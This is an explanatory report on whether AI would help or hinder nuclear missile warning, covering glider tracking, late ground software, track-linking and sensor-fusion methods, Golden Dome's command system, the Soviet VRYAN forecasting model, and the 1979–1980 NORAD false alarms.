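Hypersonic gliders are harder to track. After a glider separates from its rocket, an infrared sensor has to find it by the heat of its passage through the air, which is much fainter than a rocket's exhaust. The glider can also turn, and the distance it can stray from its expected path grows with the square of the time since a sensor last detected it. If it can accelerate sideways at twice the acceleration of gravity, it could be 1 kilometre from its predicted position after ten seconds and 35 kilometres away after a minute, so occasional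 sightings are of little use.

Ground radars cannot fill the gap, because the Earth's curve hides low-flying objects until they are close. If we ignore the slight bending of radar beams in the atmosphere, a radar at sea level can see a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away. It can see a glider 50 kilometres up from about 800 kilometres away, a distance the glider covers in less than four and a half minutes at 3 kilometres a second. A cruise missile 100 metres above the sea comes into view at only 36 kilometres. Its jet engine also gives off far less heat than a large rocket, so infrared satellites may have trouble detecting it, and defenders may need aircraft or other sensors too.

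Orbital bombardment systems create a different problem. In *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, told the commanders that China had flown a missile that could drop nuclear warheads from orbit "with virtually no warning". Infrared satellites would still detect the launch, but they could not identify the target, because a weapon in orbit has no fixed impact point until it slows down to descend. Sensors would have to keep tracking it, around the whole Earth if necessary.

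Continuous tracking from low orbit takes many satellites, because each one passes over a given area in about ten minutes and then has to hand over to another. At least two must watch the same missile at once, because a single satellite measures only the missile's direction, and locating it requires finding where two lines of sight cross. GAO adds that a satellite moving quickly over the ground has more trouble separating a target from the background, so the processing is harder too.

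New missiles are thus a good reason to expect more data and to automate tracking, but they are weaker evidence that people will have more to read. Ten satellites following one glider produce ten streams of measurements, but the crew should see one track on a map. A large attack with many gliders would produce many tracks, though the crew would still see tracked objects rather than raw sensor data.

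### The ground software is late

Software on the ground has to combine all these measurements, and much of it is unfinished. The new high-orbit satellites depend on a ground system called FORGE, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 2024 as one of three parts of a programme at risk of delay. GAO's 2026 review still lists the modernisation of that ground system as ongoing. Software for the first medium-orbit satellites met between 26% and 50% of its requirements in January 2026.

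Each company that builds tracking satellites for the low-orbit network also supplies its own ground system. The ground systems send their tracks to two operations centres, where a common system combines them. In January 2026 the software for the first operational batch of tracking satellites met between 51% and 75% of its requirements. The SDA plans to change this arrangement for the third batch, and its officials expect the new ground system to be even more complex.

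Raytheon won a contract in 2023 for seven additional tracking satellites and asked to end it later that year. The company told GAO that it had understood the task of detecting and tracking missiles but had underestimated the rest of the work, including software to keep a satellite running by itself when it loses its network connection. The sensor subcontractor for the new high-orbit satellites reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering problems. Its testers began working around the clock, seven days a week.

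These are familiar problems in large software projects. Machine learning might help programmers write the code faster, but putting a learned model into the warning system would add another component to integrate and test.

The network that carries the data is also unproven. The SDA is relying on lasers to pass data between satellites because it believes only lasers are fast enough. It had 63 operational relay satellites in orbit by July 2026, half the planned number, but Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) described the laser network as still "dark and unproven". *SpaceX Launches 21 Satellites in Vandenberg Launch After Delay* (Turner, 2026) reports a further launch in October, apparently of more relays. If the links fail, tracks will have to be sent down by another route or wait until a satellite passes over a ground station. For the next few years,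 warning crews seem more likely to get too little data from the new satellites than too much.

### Where people do the reading

Strategic warning is different because people have to interpret much of the material. An analyst reads intercepted messages, looks at photographs of bases and compares both with last month's. A message's meaning depends on who sent it and what else was happening that day, so nobody can reduce it to a position and a speed.

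There are no public figures for the workload, but a hypothetical example shows how it grows. If satellites deliver 10,000 images a day and each takes five minutes to examine, the work takes 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Twice as many images would need twice as many people. Connecting the evidence is harder, because a warning may depend on noticing that two unremarkable reports belong together, and 10,000 reports can form about 50 million pairs. Analysts use their experience to choose which reports to compare, since nobody compares them all, and they can miss a connection that nobody expected.

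The number of things they have to watch is also growing. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the March hearing that China had more than 1,300 active satellites, over 510 of them for intelligence and surveillance. Americans have to track these satellites, and Chinese analysts presumably have their own trouble interpreting the data the satellites collect.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists radars and infrared satellites under strategic warning, as STRATCOM's 2011 instruction does. It also reports that Cotton praised AI's ability to analyse vast streams of surveillance data quickly. Surveillance data can mean photographs of a submarine base or the track of a missile, so the remark does not show which kind of work he had in mind.

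### Remedies other than AI

Hiring more analysts would spread the work of strategic warning, and people can explain their reasoning and follow up a strange report. But the workload rises most sharply in a crisis, when there is no time to recruit people, give them security clearances and teach them a region's politics. An agency that hired enough people for the worst week would have many of them underused for years. AI would not remove the staffing problem either. In 2025 testimony quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), Cotton said that STRATCOM needed data scientists with AI expertise, who are hard to find. For tactical warning, more staff would achieve little, since even thousands of people could not inspect a trillion readings a day.

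A military with too much sensor data could also buy fewer sensors. The high-orbit programme does something like this, replacing six satellites with four that carry more sensitive instruments, but Breaking Defense (2025) attributes the smaller number to the planned move to lower orbits. GAO notes that a few satellites in fixed positions are attractive targets. Losing one of four would weaken the network much more than losing one of 150. The Pentagon has therefore accepted more data in return for a network that is harder to destroy and better at following gliders.

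The commands that use the data seem to want more of it. SDA officials told GAO that they had increased the number of tracking satellites in the third batch from 54 to 72 in response to demand from military users. Those users may reasonably want better coverage and still worry about the volume of data, but their demand suggests that they expect the software to handle it.

Better sensors can also reduce the load. The low-orbit network uses wide-view sensors to search large areas and narrower ones to look more closely where another sensor has found something, so it gathers detail where it is useful instead of everywhere. A second viewing angle adds data but can make an ambiguous event much easier to judge, so data volume is a poor measure of how hard a crew's work will be.

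Of these remedies, conventional filtering has the best record in tactical warning, and engineers could extend it to some strategic warning. A program can compare two photographs of the same harbour and mark what has changed, or alert an analyst when more submarines than usual leave port. Programmers can inspect and adjust the rules these programs follow. But no list of warning signs is complete, and a government that wants to hide its preparations will try to avoid the signs it expects others to look for.

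Cotton and Correll's most detailed complaints were about agencies that keep data to themselves, a problem that sharing data would address. Correll also called for combining data from sensors in space with other intelligence to detect threats better, according to GovCIO Media. As early as 2021, GAO found that the agencies planning future infrared satellites had not formally settled their roles and responsibilities. Five years later, commands told GAO that they had too little insight into how the SDA sets requirements and when its satellites would deliver. GAO interviewed three commands, including STRATCOM. Hays adds that responsibility for modernising nuclear command remains divided among too many organisations, even though STRATCOM formally leads the effort.

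Common formats and clear responsibilities would save analysts from retyping data and chasing other agencies for it. They would also give each analyst more to read, since someone who now sees one agency's reports would see those of several and have to decide which to read first.

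## What can AI do with warning data, and where is it already used?

Software can help at six points between an infrared sensor and a president's decision. Conventional programs already do most of the work at the early points. Machine learning could add more at the later ones, but there is less evidence that it works there.

| Function | Input | Output | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared images | Possible missiles | Comparison with the local background, then rules |
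| Track linking | Detections from successive images | A path for each object | Assignment algorithms |
| Classification | Paths, brightness, radar echoes | Type of object | Physics, and stored profiles of known missiles |
| Sensor fusion | Tracks from several sensors | One combined estimate | Averages weighted by each sensor's accuracy |
| Spotting changes | Photographs, messages, intercepted signals | Alerts for analysts | Checklists of warning signs |
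| Proposing options | An assessed situation and existing war plans | Ranked courses of action | Plans prepared in advance |

There seem to be no published figures on how well machine learning performs any of these tasks in a nuclear warning system. The closest substitutes are calculations and results from civilian satellites.

### Picking a missile out of the background

The exhaust of a large missile is so bright that it is easy to detect. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) includes a calculation for a sensor in high orbit, set to allow one false alarm in a million. The signal from an intercontinental missile's plume would be about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise. The signal from the SR-71, a retired American spy plane whose skin became very hot at three times the speed of sound, would be 7.8 times as strong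 as the noise, and the sensor would detect it 99.89% of the time. A civilian jet's signal would be weaker than the noise, so the sensor would almost never detect it.

Signals weaken with the square of distance, so a sensor in low orbit, about thirty times closer, would receive a signal about 900 times stronger. The signal from the same civilian jet would then be roughly 700 times the noise. At that level, the main obstacles are sunlit cloud and warm ground, which the calculation leaves out, rather than the sensor's own noise. Machine learning is therefore most likely to help with faint objects against a cluttered background, such as gliders and cruise missiles, and least likely to help with the launch of a large rocket.

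Satellites that look for wildfires face a similar problem. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes the standard method, which finds pixels hotter than their surroundings and then applies rules to discard reflected sunlight and hot surfaces. A neural network can also use the shape and setting of a hot spot. The researchers built networks under one megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite, and found their performance competitive. Fires occupy a tiny share of the pixels, so a program that never reported a fire would still be right about almost every pixel. The imbalance is worse for missile launches, so a high accuracy score would be even less informative.

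A more useful result comes from the search for methane leaks. The older technique, a matched filter, compares each pixel with the pattern that methane should produce, but it gives too many false alarms on its own. The system in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) uses machine learning to pick out possible plumes in the filtered images, then scores each one against a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, it found 157 methane sources that earlier searches had missed.

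A warning system could work the same way, using a learned model to find faint candidates and physics to check which to keep. But the methane researchers were searching an archive, so nobody had to act on a candidate within minutes. They also had many real plumes for training their model. Space launches provide plenty of examples of rocket exhaust, but few countries have recorded many flights of another country's gliders.

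### Linking detections into tracks

Suppose a satellite is following twenty objects, and its next image contains twenty detections. The software has predicted where each object should be by now and must match each detection to an object. The first object could go with any of the twenty detections, the second with any of the remaining nineteen, and so on, which makes 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible matchings. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need 77 years.

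Fortunately, the computer can find the best matching without checking them all. A smaller case shows how. Two objects are flying along a line, and the software expects them at 0 and 3 kilometres. The new detections are at 2 and 5 kilometres, which gives these distances:

| | Detection at 2 km | Detection at 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Object expected at 0 km | 2 | 5 |
| Object expected at 3 km | 1 | 2 |

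Matching the first object to the detection at 2 kilometres and the second object to the other detection makes more sense, because it puts both objects 2 kilometres ahead of their predicted positions, for a total distance of 4 kilometres. The obvious approach, matching the closest pair first, gives a total of 6 kilometres. It joins the second object to the detection at 2 kilometres, only 1 kilometre away, but leaves the first object with a detection 5 kilometres away.

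The Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the better matching by subtraction. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from every number in that row, which turns the rows into 0, 3 and 0, 1. It then does the same for each column, leaving 0, 2 and 0, 0. Every complete matching uses exactly one number from each row and each column, so these subtractions lower every total by the same amount without changing which matching is best. Since no number is below zero, a matching made only of zeros must be the best. Here that matching pairs the first object with the detection at 2 kilometres and the second with the detection at 5.

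Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction, but the number of steps grows only with about the cube of the number of objects. Twenty objects take about 8,000 basic steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a small fraction of a second. A thousand objects take about a billion steps, which it finishes in seconds at most.

Real tracking is messier because clouds hide some objects, noise creates false detections, and new missiles appear. Engineers handle this by adding rows and columns for missed objects, false detections and new objects. When paths cross, one image may not be enough to tell the objects apart, and the software has to consider several images together. This makes it much harder to find an answer guaranteed to be the best, so programs usually keep several plausible histories and drop those that don't fit later images.

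None of these methods involves learning from examples. A model trained on enough recorded flights might improve the predictions that go into the table, for instance by estimating how a glider is likely to turn. But the huge number of possible matchings does not by itself justify using one.

### Classifying objects and combining sensors

The software can also identify an object largely from physics. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a long-range missile is usually moving slightly slower than that when its engines stop. The software can project the object's path and check whether it meets the ground. It can also compare how long and how brightly the rocket burned with stored profiles of known missiles.

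A learned classifier could combine many weak clues, such as small changes in speed or flickering in a radar echo, which might help distinguish warheads from decoys in space, or a cruise missile from a small aircraft. But its training examples would come from test flights and simulations, and an enemy would have good reason to keep its best decoys out of its own tests.

The conventional method for fusing sensor data is a weighted average. Suppose a satellite measurement places a missile 100 kilometres from a reference point, with a typical error of 3 kilometres, and a radar measurement places it at 106 kilometres, with a typical error of 1 kilometre. Each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its error, so the radar estimate counts nine times as much. The combined estimate is 105.4 kilometres, with a typical error of about 0.95 kilometres, slightly better than the radar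 alone.

This holds only if the two errors are independent. A common-cause failure, such as a faulty clock in a shared processing centre, may shift both errors in the same direction and make the combined estimate look more precise than it is. A learned model would have the same weakness unless its training examples included that fault.

Machine learning is more useful when the inputs are of different kinds, such as a radar track, a photograph and a written report, because nobody has a formula for weighing one against another. NORAD's Pathfinder is the best-known attempt to combine data from a wide range of sources. Mishra and Reiner write that it draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, whose data was previously kept in separate systems, and that operators can now assess threats faster. They give no figures for its speed or accuracy. Some of the improvement may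 come from putting the data in one place, which does not require machine learning.

### Spotting changes and proposing options

Learned software has a clearer advantage in analysing photographs. Counting the submarines in port requires recognising them first, and it is very hard to write rules that do this in shadow, under partial cover and from every angle. Mishra and Reiner describe image software that monitors mobile missile launchers and submarines, and language software that looks for shifts in diplomatic messages and intelligence reports. They are vague about how much of this is in operation. They write that language tools "could be and often are" applied in nuclear command, but they name no system that uses them.

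Recognising that a submarine has left port is much easier than knowing why. Mishra and Reiner discuss predictive software that would estimate the probability of different scenarios from weapons deployments, troop movements and supply lines. An image program can learn from thousands of labelled photographs of submarines, but there is no comparable set of examples for a program that predicts nuclear war.

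Systems that propose options are even harder to evaluate. It is easy to measure how quickly they produce options, but judging those options means predicting an enemy's response. Ordinary optimisation software can already rank plans by flight time or by which weapons are available. A language model could also draft new options and describe what might follow from each. Mishra and Reiner expect future systems to generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds.

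The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop in Washington in February 2025 where experts discussed this difficulty. Participants put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. They thought planning software would need a great deal of data about an adversary's forces and likely threats, and that the data should reflect known facts rather than theory. Almost all the available data on how a nuclear war would unfold is theoretical. There seems to be no published trial of software that proposes nuclear options to commanders.

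### What is in use now

The February workshop brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies for an unclassified discussion. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a workshop that April, for which Mishra and Reiner wrote their primer. In July it published an interview with Mishra, *Q&A* (2025). Together these give the most detailed public picture of current American use of AI, though it is still rough.

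| Use | Kind of software | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches and calculating trajectories | Rules | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Combining data for tactical warning | Rules | In use | Federation of American Scientists |
| Combining data from many sensors in Pathfinder | Machine learning | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Processing intercepted signals | "Narrow AI", kind unspecified | In use for years | Federation of American Scientists |
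| Flagging anomalies in intelligence | "Advanced AI", kind unspecified | In use | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Wider use in nuclear forces | Machine learning | Probably being explored | Federation of American Scientists |
| Text and image generation | Generative AI, including language models | Unclear | Federation of American Scientists |
| Recommending new targets during a conflict | Unspecified | Potential use | Institute for Security and Technology |

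The entries marked "in use" are most specific for the oldest software. Mishra said in the interview that AI was an unavoidable reality in many of the capabilities that "feed into" nuclear command. A program that flags unusual activity for an intelligence analyst can feed into nuclear command without being part of it, so her account is compatible with Shanahan's finding that no nuclear-armed state seems to intend to put AI directly into its command systems.

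The two organisations' evidence is also not fully independent, because the background paper for the February workshop draws on earlier work by the Institute for Security and Technology.

Some participants in the February workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, even though a mistake in such a system could start a nuclear war. They had in mind rule-based software that combines streams of data, and they became more concerned when the discussion turned to generative AI. Participants were also told that much of the American system is currently too old to support modern AI. Replacing the old equipment would remove that obstacle, and participants saw the modernisation programme as a chance to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it. They knew of no government guidance or agreed measures for making that decision.

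Participants were more relaxed about using AI for logistics and predictive maintenance. A maintenance model gets regular feedback on whether parts fail, and a mechanic can check its predictions before acting on them. Participants also thought language models might suit training, simulations and war games, but added that nobody understood the risks well.

### Golden Dome's command system

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, may give AI its first large role in responding to missile warnings. The shield's command system would use data from sensors in space and on the ground to direct weapons that shoot missiles down. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called this system its "secret sauce". According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), a consortium of nine companies is guiding the system's development, and the Pentagon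 has not published the overall design.

The first two large tests had taken place by August 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said they were meant to validate software and new connections between sensors and weapons, over longer ranges than in any earlier test. The Pentagon has not released results, and DefenseScoop's account does not mention machine learning, so the tests provide little evidence of how well AI would do the job. Gibson promised larger tests over the following year if Congress provided the money for 2027, which was uncertain at the time.

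Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system. American forces overseas might eventually use the system too, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

On September 14, 2026, Guetlein said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military could move towards more automation as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who work in the defence industry and support the programme, object in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that this describes a slider without deciding "who moves it". Someone has to judge that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy might learn what triggers the change.

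Gopalaswamy and Dant think some automation is unavoidable. An interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only if it is within range while the missile's engine is burning. In a large attack, the system would have seconds to assign interceptors to missiles, with no time for a person to approve each shot.

Matching interceptors to missiles is another assignment problem. If engineers replace the distances in the track-linking table with each interceptor's chance of missing each missile, the same algorithm finds the pairing with the fewest expected misses. Allowing several interceptors per missile makes the mathematics harder, but engineers have conventional methods for that too.

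Israel's system for warning civilians, cited as an example of successful automation, relies on rules written in advance. A radar detection can set off an alert within seconds without human approval. Israel has applied the rules to thousands of real launches, which gives its engineers far more evidence than any nuclear warning system has. Errors also do less harm, because a false siren sends people to shelters unnecessarily, while a false track in Golden Dome could make it fire a weapon.

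Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the Golden Dome contracts and found neither rules for connecting sensors to weapons nor a test to prove that such rules work. They concluded that the government had paid for interceptors, satellites and launches but "has not yet bought the decision". The nine-company consortium shows that work on the network has begun, but the government still does not seem to have ordered rules for what the network may do on its own.

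### VRYAN, a Soviet forecasting model

In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, developed a computer model to forecast a nuclear attack. It named the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and began running it in 1979.

The fullest public account comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advised the White House from outside the intelligence agencies. Its secret review, completed in February 1990, was declassified in 2015. According to the review, the KGB had told Soviet leaders that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without such a model. The database held 40,000 military, political and economic elements, each weighted by importance. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural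 resources.

The program turned all this into one number. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale. The experts who ran it believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB would warn the leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the top leadership body, reportedly received the program's results once a month.

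Fischer (1997) writes in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to assess world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. This was quite a good long-range forecast, but the mistake was to treat Soviet weakness as a sign of an American attack.

KGB analysts had built that assumption in from the start. They believed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they built a model to measure superiority. No result could have disproved this belief, because the model could not represent a much stronger United States that had no wish to attack. The choice of data added a further bias, since the designers reportedly picked the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Fischer found that memories of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941 influenced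 how Soviet leaders saw the American threat.

Nuclear weapons had made economic strength a much poorer guide to who would dare to attack. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about 1,500 warheads, roughly a quarter of the 6,100 their war plans required. This was a disastrous shortfall for the plans, but any American president would still have had to expect that many warheads in return.

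In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and ordered them to look for signs of it. The search had almost the same name as the model, RYAN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents and analyses East German files that show how the search worked. Officers watched government buildings, blood banks and the movements of senior officials. By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators. Some, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would themselves prepare for war.

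The reporting was also biased. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, recalled that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. Suppose officers watch 226 indicators, the number the East Germans could cover in 1986, and 10% look suspicious in a normal month, so headquarters receives about 23 warnings. If officers then feel obliged to include signs they would once have dismissed, and the share rises to 20%, headquarters receives about 45 warnings and the danger appears to have doubled, even though nothing has changed in Washington.

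It is not clear how many of these reports went into the computer. The East German files show no weights for the indicators and no total that would have signalled an attack. They also mention software problems that the two services apparently never solved. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, doubted that Soviet plans for computers would succeed. The American review is more definite about the model, but it often relies on what sources "reportedly" said, and censors have removed parts of the text. It is therefore easier to establish that the model's design was biased than that biased field reports affected its results.

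The model's influence on Soviet leaders is also in dispute. The review quotes an American intelligence estimate that the model contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. PFIAB thought that a number from a computer might have appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that they based war plans on it. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the RYAN search was far from operational in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer supposedly convinced Moscow that an attack was coming. Andropov was less certain than his speeches suggested. In 1981, he privately told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

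VRYAN used weights chosen by experts, whereas a machine-learning model would estimate them from examples. Because the model would have no nuclear first strike to learn from, its designers would have to use other events, such as conventional wars or past crises. That choice would shape its forecast much as the Second World War shaped VRYAN's.

American analysts also misjudged these events, without using a computer. In 1984 they dismissed the Soviet fear of attack as propaganda, and PFIAB later criticised them for being so confident on so little evidence. It recommended that in such cases analysts give leaders a few possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

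## Would AI produce fewer false alarms or more?

A biased forecast like VRYAN's can mislead leaders for years, but crews have to recognise a false missile warning within minutes. AI would probably reduce false alarms in which a sensor detects something real and the software mistakes it for a missile. It would do much less about faults in the computers and message links behind the sensors, which caused the most serious American alarms on record. And if the same AI software handled data from several sensors, their warnings could be wrong at the same time more often.

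### How often warnings are wrong

The best public count of false alerts comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of them. The report describes a three-stage process for assessing warnings. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference whenever sensor data needed explaining. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

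| Conference | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The routine conferences, almost seven a day, followed changes to the sensors or real events they detected, such as natural heat sources that resembled a rocket. Computer and communications faults were far rarer. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that these produced false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

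Such faults were rare, but they led to two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two began with real objects. On October 3, 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the experience made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one seemed to point towards the United States. Better classification might have prevented these two conferences.

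### The case for better classification

*Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) is the one exception to the lack of published results on machine learning in missile warning. It describes a US Space Force project to remove false tracks before operators see them. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about nine potential events an hour, but only about five real ones a month. These figures are the best public evidence that conventional filters leave tactical warning crews with a substantial workload.

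The new software draws on logs of past tracks and uses dozens of features, including speed, motion and altitude, to judge whether a track is real. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. Operators would then see about 1,300 false events a month instead of about 6,500.

The trial is weaker evidence about missed missiles. Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the mix matched everyday operations, only about 83 would have been, and software that misses 3.5% of real missiles would still have a 5% chance of getting all 83 right.

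Northrop Grumman, which was developing the software for delivery in early 2025, expects the problem to grow. John Stengel, a director at the company, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that "as sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get". He also described a design in which the software marks a track as probably false but still shows it to the operator. This avoids discarding a real missile but saves the operator less work than removing the track would.

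Agahi suggests AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, but according to Hart and Goldwater, the American system already did this in 1980. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) likewise think more advanced automation could reduce false alarms, but they call many of the possible benefits speculative.

### Learning about attacks that have never happened

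Horowitz and colleagues point out that a model with no nuclear attacks to learn from could at best detect that something was unusual. They add that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate quickly against an attack it fears.

This argument is strongest for strategic warning. In tactical warning, software can learn to recognise missiles from test flights, because the physics of a missile's flight is the same in a test as in an attack. But no satellite has recorded anything like a large attack, in which hundreds of plumes might appear at once and overlap, and nuclear explosions might disable some of the sensors.

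Engineers can fill the gap with simulations. They calculate a missile's path and the heat that would reach the sensor, then add cloud, sunlight and noise. Because they know which images contain missiles, they can produce millions of correctly labeled examples. But the examples contain only what the engineers thought to include. The model may also learn from flaws in the simulation. If the simulated clouds around missiles are slightly smoother than real clouds, for instance, it may treat smoothness as a sign of a missile. It would then do well on other simulated images but badly on real ones.

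Small differences between training and reality can have large effects. Suppose software gives each track a score. False tracks average 0 and real missiles average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the software reports anything above 4. It would report about 3 in 100,000 false tracks and miss 2.3% of real missiles.

Suppose a new satellite views the clouds from a different angle, which raises the average score of false tracks from 0 to 1. About 135 in 100,000 would get through, more than 40 times as many as before. If an enemy then builds missiles with dimmer exhaust that score 5 on average instead of 6, the software would miss 16% of them. Rule-based software can fail in the same way, as when sunlight reflected from high cloud caused a false alarm in a new Soviet satellite system in 1983.

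Retraining can correct these errors once someone has noticed them. Stengel said that developers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, but can do so only after learning how the weapons behave. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment recommends testing AI on data from conditions like those it would face in military use, even when that data is highly sensitive. Real data from a mass attack does not exist, so testers too would have to simulate one.

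Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that models based on deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, can report with high confidence objects that are not there. In a warning system, they might report a nonexistent missile or miss a real one. Saltini's examples come from other uses of AI, so they show that such errors are possible, but not how often they would occur in missile warning.

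### A test scenario on live screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and at two Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display, though nobody established exactly how. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, which might have been a human error, a computer error or both.

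The false data lasted three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that there was no attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that it took less than six minutes, in a report included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). By the end of the alarm, at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that bomber crews went to their aircraft.

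Independent sensor data exposed the error. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The false display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, and their officers noticed the contradiction in less than a minute.

A better classifier would not have helped, because the sensors were already right. Software could have compared the display with the sensors and flagged the mismatch within seconds, but a simple rule could do that. Machine learning might have made things worse. A model trained on simulated attacks and placed after the point where the test data entered would have received a realistic simulated attack much like its training examples, and might have classified it as real with high confidence.

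Developing AI would also require more simulated attack data, which engineers would have to keep out of live systems. This was difficult in 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more leaks of test data on consecutive days that March. In one, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly after a confused instruction. Crews recognised both errors at once because they knew tests were under way. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

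The 1979 alarm could have been much harder to dismiss if the radars had happened to detect an unrelated launch. Wright notes that such a detection would have made the situation more serious, and that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time. At the Space Force's more recent rate of about five real events a month, the chance of one starting in any given eight minutes is about one in a thousand. The chance would be higher during a war, because missile launches are more frequent, and crews would also have more reason to expect an attack.

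### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific later took off. Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false, but the alarm lasted about half an hour, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. The same fault caused a six-second alarm on May 28 and a 17-minute alarm on June 6.

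Investigators traced the fault to a chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a machine that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

The false data was easy to doubt. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. The command posts' screens also did not match. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screen showed no attack, because its data took a different route.

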